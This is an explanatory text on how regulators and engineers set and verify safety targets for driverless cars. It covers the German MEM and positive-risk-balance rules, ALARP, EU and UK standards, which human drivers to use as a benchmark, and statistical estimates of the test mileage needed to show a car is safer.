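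The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality or MEM, starts from the death rate of children between about 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group. It takes this rate to be 2 in 10,000 a year, assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, and allows each system a twentieth of the total. A new system may therefore kill no more than 1 in 100,000 of the people exposed to it each year. Both inputs are open to question. Nobody has counted the 20 systems, and the death rate can be lower than the rule assumes. In Britain in 1999, by HSE's figures, about 1 in 6,900 boys and 1 in 8,700 girls between 5 and 14 died, already well below 2 in 10,000.

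Aviation has the most famous safety limit, one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived it from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused around a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided this rate equally among them, so the limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable, because engineers can easily be wrong about a probability that small.

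Safety integrity levels, from the industrial standard IEC 61508, apply to a single safety function, such as the emergency stop on a robot arm. For functions that work continuously, level 1 allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 to 1 million hours. Each level is ten times stricter than the one before, so level 4 allows one per 100 million to 1 billion hours.

These rates cover random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard prescribes careful development methods for it instead of a failure rate. This leaves a serious gap for driverless cars, which can be dangerous even when nothing has broken.

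### The European figure for driverless cars

The EU's 2022 rules also contain a number, though only in a footnote. The European Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, "could be considered" when an automated driving system comes onto the market. It based this figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

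To compare this with the American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one has to assume a speed. At 30 miles per hour:

1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 × 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The European figure is therefore about three times stricter than the record of American drivers in 2013. Safer roads in Europe may explain part of the difference.

The result depends heavily on speed, because a limit per hour allows more deaths per mile for slower vehicles, which take longer to cover the same distance. At 60 miles per hour, the European figure is more than six times stricter than the American rate, while a shuttle traveling at 9 miles per hour could meet it with the same number of deaths per mile as American drivers.

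The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ covers one type of failure, while the European figure of 10⁻⁷ for driverless cars covers deaths from all causes. The hundredfold difference therefore doesn't mean that aircraft have to be a hundred times safer than driverless cars.

Comparisons with the railway rules are more useful. Somebody who spends an hour a day in a car that just meets the European figure could run a risk of up to 1 in 27,000 a year, nearly four times the MEM limit. Under HSE's bands, that risk is tolerable only if the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

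The European Transport Safety Council wanted the EU to demand better safety than current accident data show, and to count serious injuries as well as deaths. It argued that automated driving should help the EU meet its road safety targets rather than merely maintain the status quo.

### Applying ALARP to a driverless car

ALARP can require a system to be much safer than a human driver. In 2013 about 1 in 9,700 Americans died on the roads, slightly more than HSE's limit for the public. The comparison is rough, because HSE meant the limit for risks that other people impose, and many of those who died were driving. If a system ten times safer did all the driving, the risk would fall to about 1 in 97,000.

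The system would then satisfy a criterion based on human drivers many times over, but under ALARP the company would still have to fit any device whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Only a system about a hundred times safer than the drivers of 2013 would reach the broadly acceptable band, and even there the company should not ignore cheap improvements. The duty also grows with time, because a sensor that is too expensive this year may be reasonably practicable in five years, when its price has fallen.

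This is the strength of ALARP, but it could also lead to more deaths. Suppose that extra sensors make robotaxis so expensive that passengers go back to driving themselves. HSE discusses the same problem on the railways, where higher fares might push people into cars, which are more dangerous than trains. It concludes that the railway company doesn't have to consider this, because the company controls only its fares and not how people travel, and that the question is for the government. A robotaxi company could therefore follow ALARP, and more people could still die than if it had fitted fewer sensors.

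The approach is weakest when nobody knows the probabilities. In such cases, HSE considers credible scenarios, up to the worst possible case, and requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm could be irreversible. For example, regulators can treat a suspected carcinogen as if it definitely caused cancer. HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

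This is sensible, but a company can't work out from it how much to spend. In the city of 500,000, where the disproportion factor was 2, the company would have to buy the cameras if they would prevent three deaths in ten years, but could refuse them if they would prevent two. No company could measure such a small difference before release. It would have to rely on simulations and judgement, and a slightly more optimistic engineer would get the opposite answer.

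Perhaps for this reason, the main rules for approving automated vehicles don't use ALARP as their criterion. The EU and the UN use human benchmarks instead. Australia has come closer to ALARP. Its National Transport Commission proposed in 2022 that the companies behind automated driving systems have a general duty to make them safe so far as is reasonably practicable.

Britain, where ALARP comes from, has chosen a different standard for driverless cars. The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) require the cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. One principle is that cars should seek to minimise risk to everyone on the road, but unlike ALARP, it includes no test of cost. A company that runs robotaxis may still owe the public an ALARP duty as an employer under the 1974 Act, separately from the approval of its cars.

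The government also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. British fleets will be too small for some time to show whether they meet such a target, and crash figures will only be available after the minister has to decide. Officials will instead assess how a car behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to bad weather. The consultation on the draft ran until September, and the government expects the full framework to be in place by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

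## Safer than which human driver, and by how much?

The EU, the UN and Britain all compare automated cars with human drivers. But human drivers include teenagers, taxi drivers with thirty years' experience and people who have been drinking, so a car can be safer than some of them and more dangerous than others. A regulator also has to decide whether a car that is only slightly safer is good enough.

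### Positive risk balance

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. They included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules.

Rule 2 allows the authorities to license an automated system only if it is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this "a positive balance of risks", and engineers now call it a positive risk balance. Rule 3 adds that if the balance is "fundamentally positive", residual risks that the technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

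The commission wanted harm to fall to zero and thought that cars that never crash might exist one day, but it did not make zero harm a condition of release. The two rules do not specify which human drivers to compare the car with, how to weigh a death against a broken leg, or how large the improvement has to be.

The commission required more than a positive balance. Manufacturers must also design cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and keep improving cars already sold where this is possible and reasonable. The commission compared automated systems with airbags. If a malfunctioning airbag kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. These requirements come close to adding an ALARP duty to the comparison with human drivers.

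The commission also refused to offset one person's life against another's, but it accepted that engineers may program a car to keep casualties low if this reduces the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone. A positive risk balance is a weaker requirement, because total harm can fall while cyclists, for example, become less safe.

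Two years later, engineers from 11 companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, used the German rule as the starting point for an industry guide. In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) chose as their benchmark the average human driver in the same operating conditions as the automated system. They added that a slightly negative balance might be acceptable in rare situations if the balance across all situations stayed positive. For example, a car could be worse than people at avoiding a sofa on the motorway if it made up for this by hitting fewer other cars.

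Even the average driver's safety record is not easy to beat. According to Wood and colleagues, Germans drive about 300,000 km between crashes of any severity and about 700,000 km in a lifetime, so a typical driver has two or three crashes, most of them minor.

The idea then moved into international standards. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), the technical report ISO/TR 4804, repeats parts of the industry guide almost word for word. It pairs a positive risk balance with the avoidance of unreasonable risk. It treats evidence from before release, such as a check that the designers followed the guidelines for the car's displays, as a leading measure, and crash statistics from later use as a lagging measure. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), the specification ISO/TS 5083, replaced this report and lists a "quantitative risk balance" as one of several example solutions for setting acceptance criteria.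 It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it came out.

Engineers still disagree about how a positive balance relates to the absence of unreasonable risk, a debate that *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"* tries to clarify. A car can have a positive balance and still pose an unreasonable risk. For example, if it prevents thousands of crashes but regularly fails to detect wheelchairs, most people would call the risk to wheelchair users unreasonable. Koopman and Widen therefore treat a positive balance as only one of six conditions, all of which a car must meet.

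### From a rule to a number

Engineers at BMW have developed a method for showing that a car meets the German rule. Their example is a hypothetical system that drives on German motorways at up to 130 km/h while a person stays ready to take over. They measure how safe human drivers are by the average distance between collisions.

The hard part is deciding which collisions to count. The engineers include a crash at 180 km/h because the system would have prevented it by never driving that fast. They would leave out crashes caused by heavy snow if the system doesn't operate in snow, because a person would still have to drive then. German accident statistics are not detailed enough to separate all these cases. The engineers also count crashes regardless of who was at fault, since courts often reconsider whom the police blamed.

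Even with the right crashes, the benchmark changes from year to year. The average distance between fatal collisions involving cars on German motorways varied between 591 million and 782 million km. Two companies with identical systems could therefore face requirements that differed by about a third, just because they started in different years. To avoid this, the BMW engineers average five years of data and then set the target two standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how far the yearly figures typically lie from their average.) If the average were 700 million km and the standard deviation 75 million, the target would be:

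700 + 2 × 75 = 850 million km

A system that just reached this target would have about 18% fewer fatal collisions per kilometre than human drivers.

This margin depends on how much the statistics fluctuate, which has little to do with how much safety people want. A country with ten times as much traffic would probably have steadier figures and so a smaller margin. The engineers recommend a second safety factor to cover unknowns about the system itself, such as how well its sensors will work in practice. Drug developers use a factor of 10 when they are unsure what dose is safe for people. For cars, the factor could shrink as evidence accumulates, but the engineers do not specify its size.

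The BMW engineers estimate the risk balance before release by simulating the same traffic situations with a human driver and with the automated system. They then weight the results by how often each kind of conflict appears in German accident statistics. For their invented system, they predicted 31.8% fewer crashes overall.

The improvement varied widely by situation. The risk of a collision fell by 57.3% when another car cut in, but by only 11.5% when the automated car passed a motorway entrance. In a few situations, such as approaching the end of a traffic jam, the system was no better than the simulated human, or slightly worse. It also created a new danger by braking to a stop in its lane, where other cars could run into it, if the person did not take over when asked. A positive balance can therefore include some people who die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

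The result also depends on how the human driver is simulated. If the simulated driver brakes too late, almost any automated car will seem safer than the human. The automated system in the example is hypothetical, so the 31.8% only illustrates the method.

Because a single percentage doesn't show the many choices behind it, the engineers make the calculation part of PrOACT-URL, a framework from drug regulation. The letters stand for eight steps: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk attitude and linked decisions. The company works through the steps up to uncertainty, and a committee from its departments weighs the good effects against the bad. The regulator then decides how much risk to tolerate, and whether the decision fits earlier ones and would set a precedent. Unlike the ALARP calculation, PrOACT-URL puts no monetary value on accidents.

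Makers of drugs and automated cars both know little about rare harms before release and have to watch for them afterwards. But a drug company normally has to test its product on patients and compare them with patients who did not receive it. The carmaker mostly compares one simulation with another, and its own committee judges the result. A regulator who sees only the final percentage therefore knows much less than one deciding on a new drug, and should also ask for the crash data and the model of the human driver.

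### Which driver?

In an invented city, robotaxis have 60 injury crashes per 100 million miles. The table compares that rate with the rates for three groups of human drivers on the same streets.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per 100 million miles | The robotaxi has |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 80 | 25% fewer |
| Drivers of new cars | 65 | 8% fewer |
| Careful and competent drivers | 50 | 20% more |

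The company can truthfully advertise that its cars are 25% safer than human drivers, even though they are more dangerous than a good human driver.

The average of all drivers is the easiest benchmark to calculate, because police and insurers already record crashes without sorting drivers by quality. It is useful for judging whether a city's roads become safer when robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If mainly careful people switch to robotaxis that only match this average, and the drunk drivers keep driving, the city will have more crashes than before.

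Comparing robotaxis only with new cars removes some of the advantage that comes from the vehicle. The benchmark gets stricter over time because human-driven cars are improving. L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving, assumed that 7.5% of the cars in its benchmark had automatic emergency braking. As that share grows, human drivers will have fewer crashes, and an automated car that never changes could go from being safer than the benchmark to being less safe.

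Lawmakers have increasingly chosen the careful and competent driver as the benchmark. The UN's Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, took this approach in 2020, when it applied to speeds of up to 60 km/h. Nolte and colleagues point out that Regulation 157, unlike the EU's 2022 rules, does not tie this benchmark to the conditions in which the system operates. Read literally, the regulation could let a manufacturer claim credit for not hitting pedestrians on roads where there are none.

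Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: a self-driving car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The second standard is close to requiring zero failures, although it would still allow crashes that other people cause. According to the UK government, everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about everything beyond that. The Law Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers.

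The UK government (2022) proposed that self-driving cars should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It argued that the law already requires this standard of people, so it should require the same of machines, and that such a driver is safer than the average one. In the consultation, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others feared that the cars would not meet even this one.

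The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then combined two standards. The government must write its safety principles so that automated cars are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and so that British roads become safer than they would otherwise have been. A car could meet one standard without the other. If robotaxis drove as well as careful people but drew most of their passengers from buses, they would add traffic and possibly deaths. If they drove slightly worse than careful people but mostly carried people who would otherwise have driven drunk, deaths would fall.

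The careful and competent driver is hard to use as a benchmark because nobody has crash records for this group. Leaving out crashes that involve alcohol is a start, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles that sober people drive, and official statistics rarely show who was sober on trips that ended safely. Carefulness is even harder to measure. British officials will instead judge behaviour under five themes, which the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) lists as vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

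This fits how ordinary people think about driving. In six government-commissioned workshops, participants easily described what careful drivers do, but rarely mentioned statistics or outcomes. They also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and accepted it more readily once they understood it meant better than average. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

Driving well in a test is only indirect evidence that an automated car is safe. The car may keep a perfect following distance and signal at every turn, yet still have a rare fault that no human driver has, so officials also need crash rates.

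Waymo compares its cars with an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches whatever is about to cause a crash. The company can put this driver and its software through the same simulated emergencies. The UK government thinks such a driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions". The imaginary driver is better in one respect, because even careful people sometimes look the wrong way. But the benchmark tests how a driver responds to an emergency, and careful people also avoid many emergencies by slowing down early, so a car could match the imaginary driver's reactions and still get into emergencies too often.

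### Which roads, and which car?

The choice of road can affect the benchmark as much as the choice of driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a general national death rate as the target, because the benchmark should come from the conditions in which the car will operate. Wood and colleagues give an average of 228 million km between fatal crashes in the United States, and 661 million km on German motorways.

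A system that drives only on German motorways and has one fatal crash every 400 million km would have 43% fewer fatal crashes per kilometre than American drivers, but 65% more than human drivers on those motorways. The two comparisons differ partly because the countries differ, but road type alone can have a similar effect. If the death rate per kilometre is five times as high on a region's most dangerous type of road as on its safest, a system that stays on the safest type could have twice the death rate of the human drivers around it and still be well below the regional average.

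The vehicle can also distort the comparison. A strong body, good airbags and automatic braking reduce deaths whether a person or a computer is driving, so a safe vehicle can make up for bad driving by the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" and list it among the problems with judging a car by its net effect on safety.

Suppose human drivers in typical older cars make 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance, a rate that leads to 100 deaths a year across a country. A robotaxi's software makes 150 such mistakes over the same distance, but the robotaxi is a new vehicle, and its safety features halve the chance that a mistake kills someone.

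| Driver and vehicle | Dangerous mistakes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Person in an older car | 100 | 100 |
| Software in a new car | 150 | 75 |
| Person in a new car | 100 | 50 |

The robotaxis cause 25% fewer deaths than the cars they replace, although their software drives considerably worse than a person. If people drove the same new cars, deaths would fall by half.

A regulator should not necessarily object. A life saved by an airbag matters as much as one saved because the car stopped in time. If people would otherwise keep their old cars, approving the robotaxis would save 25 lives a year. But a government could save more lives without any robotaxis by requiring automatic braking in all new cars or subsidising the replacement of old ones.

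The benefits may also go to different people from those at risk. Airbags and a strong car body mainly protect the people inside, so a company that relied on them could let its software take more chances with pedestrians. Besides a positive risk balance, Koopman and Widen want a separate requirement that companies avoid negligent driving by the computer. Under that requirement, a robotaxi that runs red lights is unacceptable even if it has excellent airbags.

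Both comparisons are worth making. Comparing robotaxis with the whole existing fleet shows whether they make the roads safer today, and comparing them with people in equivalent cars shows whether the software drives well. A company that publishes only the more flattering comparison should have to explain why.

### How much safer?

A positive risk balance requires only some improvement, so a car that prevented one crash in a thousand would pass. Many people would want a larger margin before letting computers drive. The case against waiting for a larger margin comes mainly from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves.

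In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared three policies for the United States, which would let companies sell automated cars once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve.

Over 15 years, the permissive policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over 30 years, it was never worse in any condition Kalra and Groves explored. At best, waiting led to about the same number of deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

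Most of this large benefit comes from later, much safer cars, and early release helps mainly by making those cars arrive sooner. Rough arithmetic shows why. Around 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year. If ten years later they drove half of all miles and were 80% safer, they would prevent about 14,000 a year.

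The case for early release depends on cars improving on the road, where companies find rare problems that they would miss in tests. If the cars stayed 10% safer forever, they would prevent only 3,500 deaths a year even if they drove every mile in the country. A company could also improve its software without selling it widely, through simulation and supervised driving. The faster it can learn that way, the less harm a delay does. The permissive policy would be worse overall only if early release made later cars worse or led fewer people to use them.

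Suppose that crashes by early cars cause a public backlash and a five-year ban, after which progress resumes where it stopped. If mature autonomous cars would save 14,000 lives a year, the ban would lead to up to 70,000 additional deaths. Delaying release by two years to make the cars safer would lead to up to 28,000. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a ban by more than 40 percentage points (28,000 ÷ 70,000). A three-month delay would have to reduce it by only 5 points. The threat of a backlash can therefore easily justify postponing a release to fix a known fault, but it is a much weaker argument for waiting until cars are nearly perfect.

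Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, argued for early release in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes him as saying, "If we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time." The British government has used a similar argument against requiring cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver. It expects that a stricter standard would delay the cars and therefore their safety benefits, and companies told it that nobody had defined such a standard or knew how to measure it. But the government's starting point is much stricter than Kalra and Groves's. In the invented city, a car that is 10% safer than the average driver has 72 injury crashes per 100 million miles, 44% more than careful and competent drivers have. RAND's result therefore doesn't support the British standard over a lower one. Taken at face value, it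 suggests that Britain's standard is already too strict.

The moral objection to early release is that it puts today's road users at risk to benefit future ones. A cyclist killed by an immature robotaxi gains nothing from the safer cars of 2040 and never agreed to take part in what is, in effect, a test.

One reply is that waiting also kills people who never agreed to it. Human drivers will hit some cyclists while regulators wait for better robotaxis, and these cyclists have as much claim to protection as those robotaxis would hit. If the cars really are 10% safer, fewer people die from the first year onwards, so today's road users as a group sacrifice nothing. Another reply is that society already lets teenagers drive, although they crash more than average, because nobody can become a good driver without practice.

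The comparison with teenagers is the weaker reply, because a teenager's mistakes affect one car at a time, whereas a software fault can affect a whole fleet. The argument about today's road users is much stronger, but it applies to them as a group, not to each person. Cars that are safer overall could still be more dangerous for cyclists, who would then bear the extra risk for other people's benefit. The German commission's vaccination analogy suggests a reasonable condition, that early release should lower the risk for everyone, or at least not raise it for anyone. The commission also wrote that introducing automated cars may be an ethical duty if it can prevent harm, so its rules give no general support for waiting.

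A more practical reason for a margin is that the forecast may be wrong. Suppose a company knows from experience that a new car's true crash rate can be up to 30% higher than its simulations predict. A car it expects to be 10% safer than human drivers could then be 17% more dangerous (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). To be confident that the car is really 10% safer, the company would have to predict an improvement of at least 31% (0.9 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.69).

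A margin of this kind can shrink as forecasts improve. A regulator could require a generous margin before approving a small fleet, compare the fleet's crash record with the forecast, and accept a smaller margin for the next thousand cars if the forecast was right. Such a margin is also much smaller than the four- to fivefold improvement that people ask for in some surveys, so forecast uncertainty would have to be very large to justify that demand by itself.

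## How many miles would show that a system is safer than a human driver?

To show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, a company could drive the cars and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would have to drive anywhere from 275 million to more than 200 billion miles, depending on what the company wants to show and how much safer its cars really are.

### Miles without a death

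The fewest miles are needed when the test cars kill nobody. If p is again the chance of a death in one mile, and R = 1 − p, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891.

Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers could have a clean record by luck, with probability Rⁿ. The company has to drive far enough to make that luck improbable. The confidence level C is the chance that cars this dangerous would have killed somebody by then:

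C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for n gives the distance:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(R) is −0.0000000109, so n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks.

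There is a shortcut. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and 2.996 is almost 3, so

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for any rare event. To show that a system meets the EU's suggested limit of one death in 10 million hours, a company needs 30 million hours without a death. The test takes longer where human drivers are safer. On German motorways, they average 661 million km between fatal crashes, so a company needs almost 2 billion km without one to show that its system is at least as safe.

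The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. The 275 million miles rise to 422 million at 99% confidence and fall to 64 million at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components. ISO 21448 does not require any particular level, according to Betschinske and colleagues. A company could therefore cut its test driving by about three quarters, without making the car any safer, by choosing 50%.

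"95% confidence" means that if 100 companies had cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and each drove 275 million miles, about five of them would finish without a death. It doesn't mean that a car with a clean record has a 95% chance of being safe. That chance also depends on how many dangerous cars take the test, which the formula doesn't take into account.

### What a death does to the figure

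A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that allows no deaths. If the test is 275 million miles long, a car that is 20% safer than human drivers has a 91% chance of failing. The chance is 78% for a car that is twice as safe and about a quarter for one that is ten times as safe.

If the company wants to allow for one death, it has to drive so far that cars at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of causing one death or none. Let λ be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause on average over that distance. The chance of no deaths is e^(−λ) and the chance of exactly one is λ × e^(−λ), so the condition is

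e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05

The solution is λ = 4.74, and dividing by p gives 435 million miles. The same method works for larger numbers of deaths.

| Deaths in the test | Deaths expected from human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

With one death, the company has to drive a distance over which human drivers would have killed almost five people. With ten deaths, it has to drive a distance over which they would have killed 17, which is a much smaller relative advantage. Modest improvements therefore take long tests to detect, since short tests can only detect enormous ones.

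The company must decide in advance how many deaths it will allow. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles, has one death, and then extends the test to 435 million. Cars no safer than human drivers now get two attempts to pass, which raises their chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against such extensions. Sequential tests let a company check the results as it goes along, but they rarely shorten a test that has no failures. They mainly help when failures occur, because the company doesn't have to start again from zero.

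### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

So far the company has shown only that its cars are no worse than human drivers. If it wants to estimate their actual death rate, it needs many more deaths, because small counts vary so much by chance. When the expected number of deaths is x, the count typically varies by about √x, and a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √x. For an estimate within 20%, this margin must be a fifth of x:

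x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At the human rate, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

Now suppose that the cars really are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the company wants to prove that they are better than human drivers. The gap between the two rates has to be larger than the margin of error. Because the company is only interested in whether its cars are better, it can use a one-sided margin, with 1.645 in place of 1.96:

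n = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × (1.645 ÷ (0.218 × 10⁻⁸))² ≈ 5 billion miles

Over this distance, the cars would kill about 43 people and human drivers about 54. The fleet of 100 cars would need about 225 years to drive it. A trade article, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the distance as 500 billion miles, but the same fleet would take almost 23,000 years to drive that far.

After 5 billion miles, the company would still have only a 50% chance of success, because the cars would kill more than 43 people about half the time. An 80% chance requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars are only 5% safer. A law can easily require a positive risk balance without setting a margin, but when the true improvement is small, it is almost impossible to verify that the cars meet this requirement for deaths.

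Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
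| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if the cars are 20% safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures depend on the human death rate being known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. By the end of a 225-year test, a company would be comparing its cars with an outdated human rate. The distances are impractical only for small fleets, since Americans together drive 11 billion miles in less than a day and a half.

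### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight control system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

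They also examined whether engineers could shorten the test by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend had continued, reaching the target would have required removing 23 bugs. But each successive bug causes failures less often, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

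The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose that someone knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They showed that, on one way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

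t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, a system must first work for a billion hours without failure. The invented robotaxi company with 20 million miles and no deaths would have a 50% chance of driving another 20 million miles without a death, but only a 10% chance of driving another 180 million.

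Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to a company's past successes. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nobody had any earlier reason to trust it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

Driverless cars are easier to test than aircraft software. Butler and Finelli called a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and thought companies could rarely afford to test more than ten units. At 30 miles per hour, human drivers cause about three deaths in 10 million hours, just outside that range, and a robotaxi company can run thousands of cars. But a car ten times safer would fall within the range, so testing gets harder as the technology improves.

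Using two systems that check each other can reduce the testing a company needs, but only if it knows how often they fail together. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. The company could then test each sensor on 30,000 pedestrians instead of testing the pair on 300 million. But if the radar also misses one in 100 of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both will miss one in a million, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. To measure how often the camera and radar fail together, the company would need the long test it was trying to avoid.

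### What prior evidence buys

Before a robotaxi goes on the road, its makers have reviewed the design, run simulations and tested the brakes. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor count this evidence. The assessor uses it to set a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and updates the prior as the cars drive.

A full prior needs a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody has evidence for all of them. When a test produces few or no deaths, the assessor's guesses about the rest can decide the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that these cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers". The method then considers all the priors that fit this statement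 and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the cars' safety.

If nobody dies in the test, the worst case is easy to describe. Either the cars only just meet the engineering goal, or they are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Let θ be the confidence that the cars meet the goal, ε the death rate that the goal allows, and p the human rate. The distance needed for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is then

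n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

| Confidence before the test that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

At 50% the answer is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's. Strong prior evidence reduces the required driving by about 200 million miles, while an assessor with little trust in the car needs much more driving than the classical formula requires. In the last row the company needs no test driving, because the assessor already believed what the test was supposed to show.

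The required mileage depends little on the goal of a hundredfold improvement. If the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are just ten times safer, it rises only from 69 to 76 million miles. The 90% confidence is much harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from the record of similar systems and from a backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. The argument for the backup is reasonable when it reacts to a computer crash, but much less convincing when the danger is a pedestrian whom neither the main system nor the backup has noticed.

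With 90% prior confidence and one death, the method requires about 1.6 billion miles, 22 times as many as with no deaths and almost four times the classical 435 million. The worst case is now that cars that meet the goal are almost perfect. A death would then be nearly impossible for them, so it counts heavily against the belief that the cars meet the goal. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car could do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Nobody can measure this limit, but changing it to one in 100 billion miles would reduce the requirement to about 710 million miles.

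They also consider what happens when the company moves to a new city or installs new software. Suppose its cars have passed the test with 69 million miles in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the company needs no further miles there. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor's strong confidence in the design applied only there.

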